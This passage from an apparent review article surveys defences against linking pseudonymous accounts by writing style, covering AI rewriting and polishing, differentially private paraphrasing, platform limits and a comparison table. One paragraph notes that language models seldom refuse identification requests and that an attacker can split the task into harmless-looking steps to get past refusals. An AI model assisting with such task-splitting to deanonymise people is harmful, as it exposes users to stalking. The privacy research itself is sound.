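Changing a post's style doesn't remove the facts it discloses. If the laboratory worker's post mentions a greyhound and a small town, a rewrite that preserves its meaning will mention them too. The fact-matching system built by Lermen and colleagues would therefore work almost as well on the rewritten post. Defeating it requires making the facts vaguer, for instance by changing the greyhound to "a pet" and the town to "where I live". Lermen and colleagues describe this kind of anonymisation as a more targeted defence for ordinary text, but they cite evidence that the remaining details can still reveal sensitive facts. Making facts vaguer also makes posts less useful, since someone asking about local clinics has to say where they live.

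Posts rewritten by a language model may carry that model's recognisable style. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon identified the right company for about 98% or more of the texts generated by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though that test used fully generated texts rather than rewritten posts. Many people share each of these styles, so a matching style is weak evidence that two accounts have the same owner. But it might make an account stand out in a forum where hardly anyone uses a language model.

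### Does polishing hide a writer by accident?

Many people who use language models to polish their writing aren't trying to hide their identity, but polishing tends to remove features that help distinguish them from other people. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) lists shouting, swearing, repeated punctuation and intensifiers among the features that style guides call excessive and polishing removes.

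In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2026) used three language models to polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts written before the release of ChatGPT. Polishing reduced the variance of writing complexity, a measure of how much the texts differed from each other, by 21% to 50% where the change was statistically significant. However, the variance of the abstracts rose slightly when Llama 3 corrected their grammar. The polished texts mostly kept their meaning, with 87% of similarity scores between the original and polished versions above 0.95 out of 1.

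Sourati and colleagues also tested whether classifiers could still infer personal traits from polished text. The average F1 score fell by about 6 percentage points. For gender it fell from 0.69 to 0.62, compared with 0.50 for guessing, so the classifier kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. For age group it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 for guessing. But the classifiers were trained only on unpolished text, so an attacker who trained on polished text might recover some of the loss.

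Polishing makes accounts harder to link only if it shrinks the differences between people by a larger proportion than the variation within each person's writing. Suppose writers' average sentence lengths typically differ by ten words, and one person's average differs by five words between two accounts. If polishing halves both numbers, their writing varies less, but the writers are as easy to tell apart as before. A method such as Burrows's Delta, which divides each difference by the typical spread, would cancel out the change completely.

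If an owner polishes only one account with a language model, it looks less like the other, but an attacker could run the unpolished account through a similar model before comparing them. If the owner polishes both, the accounts become more similar to each other, but also to those of everyone else who uses the same model.

Desai and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. A detector labelled 770 of the 1,559 public peer reviews they studied as AI-generated, and the models they tested named the right author for only 1% to 4% of these. Opus 5.5 named the right author for 28% of the rest. This suggests that heavy use of AI can hide a writer quite well. But a model may have supplied the ideas as well as the wording in some of the AI-labelled reviews, and the people who used AI may have been less well known. None of these studies polished the text of two accounts with the same owner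 and then tried to link them, so it is still uncertain how polishing affects linking.

### Differentially private rewriting

Most of these defences come with no promise about what a cleverer attacker could do. Differential privacy offers one in mathematical form. For a dataset, it limits how much the published result can depend on whether any one person's data are included. For a single post, researchers use a version called local differential privacy. A random rewriting method satisfies it if, for every two possible original texts A and B and every possible output:

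Pr(output | A) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(output | B)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 1, no output is more than 2.7 times as likely from one original as from another. An attacker who thought two originals equally likely before seeing the output could therefore be at most 73% confident in one of them afterwards. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is almost useless.

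The guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's method or background knowledge. It covers facts as well as style, so strong protection also destroys meaning. If ε is small, a question about medication and a question about centrifuges must produce nearly the same range of rewrites, so a rewrite cannot preserve much of either question. Keeping rewrites useful to readers requires a larger ε, which weakens the protection.

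The protection also weakens with each post. Under the standard rule for combining results, 100 posts rewritten with ε = 0.1 have a total ε of up to 10. The guarantee covers only the rewritten text, not older posts, usernames, posting times or what other people reveal. Backes and colleagues prove that firm guarantees against disclosure are impossible in general on the open web, where an attacker may have other sources and nobody can clean all the data. Lermen and colleagues argue that differential privacy was designed for structured databases and is poorly suited to the kind of attack they study.

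DP-Prompt, a method from 2023, uses a language model to paraphrase text with local differential privacy. The model picks each word at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely words. At a high temperature, the output depends less on the original text but also preserves less of its meaning. Clipping the model's scores for possible words to a fixed range limits how much the original can influence each choice.

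In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared DP-Prompt with their own system, SEAMS, which rewrites student forum posts so that universities can share them. They chose the temperature that best reproduced the original posts and left out clipping, as the main experiments in the DP-Prompt study had done. They therefore tested DP-Prompt as a practical paraphrasing method rather than as a strict privacy guarantee. In the example they printed, DP-Prompt turned a casual post into more formal prose with standard capitals.

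SEAMS tries to keep the style of a group of similar students while hiding the individual:

1. One language model summarises the post as bullet points, and another turns it into a template with the subject matter removed.
2. The system finds 20 posts in a similar style and divides them into five sets, with no student's posts in more than one set.
3. A language model writes five versions of the post, each using the summary, the template and one set of examples.
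4. The system represents each version's style as numbers, averages them, adds random noise, and releases the version closest to the result.

Li and colleagues report that rewriting posts with SEAMS made their authors harder to identify, even for a model built for attribution. The rewritten posts remained useful for tasks such as detecting confused students. Li and colleagues claim no formal privacy guarantee, although parts of the design come from differential privacy. SEAMS doesn't remove names or other identifying facts, so a university would have to do that separately.

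### What platforms and publishers can do

Platforms can make it harder to collect everyone's posts. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast software can request user data, detecting automated collection, and restricting bulk exports. These measures mainly hinder someone who wants to search a whole site. They would hardly affect a stalker who reads two accounts in a browser, and they don't protect posts that have already been archived.

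A platform could also give people a separate name in each community. On Reddit, this would stop a visitor from clicking on a username to read the person's posts in other subreddits. But separate names don't change how a person writes, and in the Reddit studies by Backes and colleagues, one person's profiles in different subreddits usually resembled each other.

Companies can make their language models refuse to identify people. Desai and colleagues found that refusals were rare when they used the models through a programming interface. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments through this interface and for 323 through the coding tool Claude Code, so more frequent refusals are possible. But Lermen and colleagues point out that an attacker can split the work into summarising, searching and ranking, which all look harmless. Refusals also do not prevent linking by word counts,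 which does not require a language model.

Publishers of research data can withhold the text, which is the most reliable way to avoid adding to the risk but prevents other researchers from checking or reusing the data. University ethics boards often forbid the release of students' writing even without names, according to Li and colleagues. Releasing rewritten posts is a compromise. Before releasing any text, a publisher can test whether current models identify the people in it, though later models may identify more of them.

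Finally, a platform could warn people before they post. It could use a measure such as (*k*,*d*)-anonymity to show how closely an account resembles its neighbours, but this cannot account for everything an attacker knows. The familiarity ratings that Desai and colleagues got from language models may give a more useful warning about recognition from memory. Even with a low rating, an attacker could still search for facts or compare the account with another.

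The table compares the defences. The last column covers tests of the defence itself, not general evidence about linking.

| Defence | Evidence it removes | Evidence it leaves | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting less | Reliable word rates | Distinctive facts, and anything a model already knows | Many tests vary the amount of text, but few follow people who chose to post less |
| Separate topics and phrases | Shared facts and conspicuous habits | Function words and unnoticed habits | Indirect evidence only |
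| Different posting times | Simultaneous posts and shared daily patterns | All the writing | Hardly tested |
| Deleting posts | Text available to new collectors | Archives, private copies and existing models | Limits are clear, benefit not measured |
| Deliberate disguise | Many features of style | Facts, and the disguise itself if the owner reuses it | Two controlled writing tasks with short essays, only one with a control group |
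| Imitation | Some of the writer's own style | Facts and habits the writer fails to copy | The same two studies, with conflicting results on how it compares with disguise |
| Tools such as Anonymouth | The features they measure | Features they ignore | Several small tests, often on the same 45 writers |
| Round-trip translation | Some wording and sentence structure | Facts, some misspellings and unchanged sentences | Several tests, with better results from newer software |
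| Language-model rewriting | Much of the wording and style | Facts, ideas and signs of AI use | Tested on several kinds of text against two recent models, but not on pairs of accounts |
| Ordinary AI polishing | Some differences between writers | Facts and part of the personal style | Good evidence on style, little on linking |
| Differentially private rewriting | Both style and facts, if ε is small | Other posts, usernames and posting times | Sound mathematics, but useful text requires a weak guarantee |
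| Limits on bulk collection | Easy access to large candidate pools | Manual searches and existing copies | Proposed, with little direct testing |
| Separate names in each community | The automatic link through a username | All the writing and posting times | Simulated on Reddit, where accounts still resembled each other |
| Withholding text | Everything in the withheld data | The same people's public posts | Follows from the definition, at the cost of losing the data |
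| Risk warnings | Nothing, unless the owner acts on them | Everything already public | Some measures predict exposure, but tests of whether warnings change behaviour are hard to find |
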